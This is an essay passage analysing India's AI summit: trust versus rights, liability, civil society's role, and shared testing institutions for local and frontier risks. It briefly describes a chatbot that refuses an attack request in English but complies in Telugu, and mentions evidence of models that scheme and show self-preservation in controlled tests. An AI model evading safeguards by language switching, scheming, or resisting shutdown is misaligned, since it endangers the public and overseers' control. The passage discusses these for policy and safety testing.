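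On this view, talk of trust mainly helped to sell AI. Some evidence supports this. Nachiappan counts more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, and Sinha (2026), in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, sees the summit as a trade event whose main purpose was investment. Investors want customers to be willing to use AI, so a summit about trust is better for business than one about danger. That explains why companies liked the theme, but it could still be useful to patients.

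The better argument is that rights are a separate issue from trust, because they concern what a system's owner owes people when it fails, whether or not they trusted it. A family that wrongly loses its food ration needs notice of the decision, a quick appeal and the missing food, and even an excellent benchmark for welfare software provides none of these.

Liability is a large part of what is missing. Panellists at one session compared AI with cars, according to NanoBits. Software companies usually limit what they owe a customer to a refund, while carmakers had to accept responsibility for safety, and seat belts, crash tests and recalls followed. Safety regulation also drove much of this change, but the comparison shows why a supplier that risks paying for a wrong dosage will test more carefully than one that risks refunding a month's subscription.

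The complaint about exclusion is only partly right. Gupta found that government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of the public events, and that multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35 per cent. Chief executives had their own roundtable, but civil society had nothing comparable. The titles of the main plenaries mostly lacked words such as "accountability", "surveillance" and "caste". His article came out the day before the summit, so it is evidence about the programme, not about what people said. Alanoca and Okolo add that the summit's only all-women panel, where the sociologist Alondra Nelson raised the exclusion of civil society, was held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day.

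On the other hand, the Global Network Initiative notes that civil society sessions were part of the main agenda, whereas civil society groups had only a limited role at Bletchley. Nelson herself welcomed the fact that the summit was not invitation-only. Amnesty's phrase "woefully absent" is therefore too strong as a description of civil society's attendance, but much closer to the truth about its influence over the texts, since the working group had no civil society members.

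Adding human rights to the declaration might not have achieved much either, since a government can promote such commitments abroad without following them at home. Gupta points out that in 2023 India got the G20 to adopt a framework for digital public infrastructure that included commitments on human rights and transparency. In the same period, India enacted a data protection law that lets the government exempt public bodies and, according to transparency campaigners, weakens the right to information.

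These critics are also dissatisfied with the earlier summits. The AI Now Institute faults the Bletchley and Seoul texts for addressing "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and covering labour, competition and children's safety much less. WITNESS called India's turn towards development a welcome shift, but incomplete without human rights. The critics want enforceable rules on present harms, which neither set of summits produced.

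### One institution for both agendas

Some people reject the choice between everyday harm and frontier risk. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, said that India faces both at once (Voice&Data, *India summit shifts AI safety concerns from ethics to law*). Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has moved towards a similar view. In New Delhi he presented human rights as a framework for safe AI (Sharma, 2026, *UN rights chief*). In September he wrote to governments and developers about "existential risks" and asked them to govern frontier models under human rights law.

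The practical version of this position is that both agendas need the same testing institutions. Checking whether a chatbot gives wrong dosages takes much the same resources as checking whether it helps with hacking. The overlap is greatest in tests of safeguards. If a chatbot refuses a request in English for help with an attack but agrees to the same request in Telugu, it treats the two languages unequally, and anyone in the world can get around the safeguard by asking in Telugu.

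The specialists overlap much less. A midwife can judge advice about bleeding in pregnancy, but judging an attack on a power station takes a hacker. Two separate teams, each with five general staff (programmers, a statistician and a negotiator, for example) and five specialists, would cost 20 salaries. If a joint institute could manage with six general staff and the same ten specialists, it would cost 16, a fifth less. That saving is worth having, but a country that can afford only eight people could hire just two specialists after the six general staff, and would still have to choose their fields.

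Ravindran doesn't think societal risks should wait until someone has dealt with existential risk, because "we have enough people to study all aspects of this". That is fair for the world as a whole, but not for Malawi, or even for India, given its small budget for trust and safety.

For most developing countries, the two specialists should work on local problems. Nobody in London will check a model's dosages in Chichewa, for example. But if the British institute finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the finding is just as valid in Lilongwe, and repeating the test there would add nothing. The same goes for loss of control, which Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks people still don't take seriously enough. He points to early evidence of models that scheme and, in controlled settings, show signs of self-preservation. Studying such behaviour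 requires close access to the strongest models, which few countries have.

This division of labour supports the working group's choice of subject, but it works only if the countries that test frontier models tell the others what they find, which they don't currently have to do. An Indian official who wants to know whether a new model can break into old hospital software depends on what its developer publishes and what the American or British government chooses to share. The leaders could have asked governments with frontier testing institutes to warn those without them about severe risks. Such a request would have been voluntary, cost almost nothing, and given developing countries a direct interest in the work begun at Bletchley.
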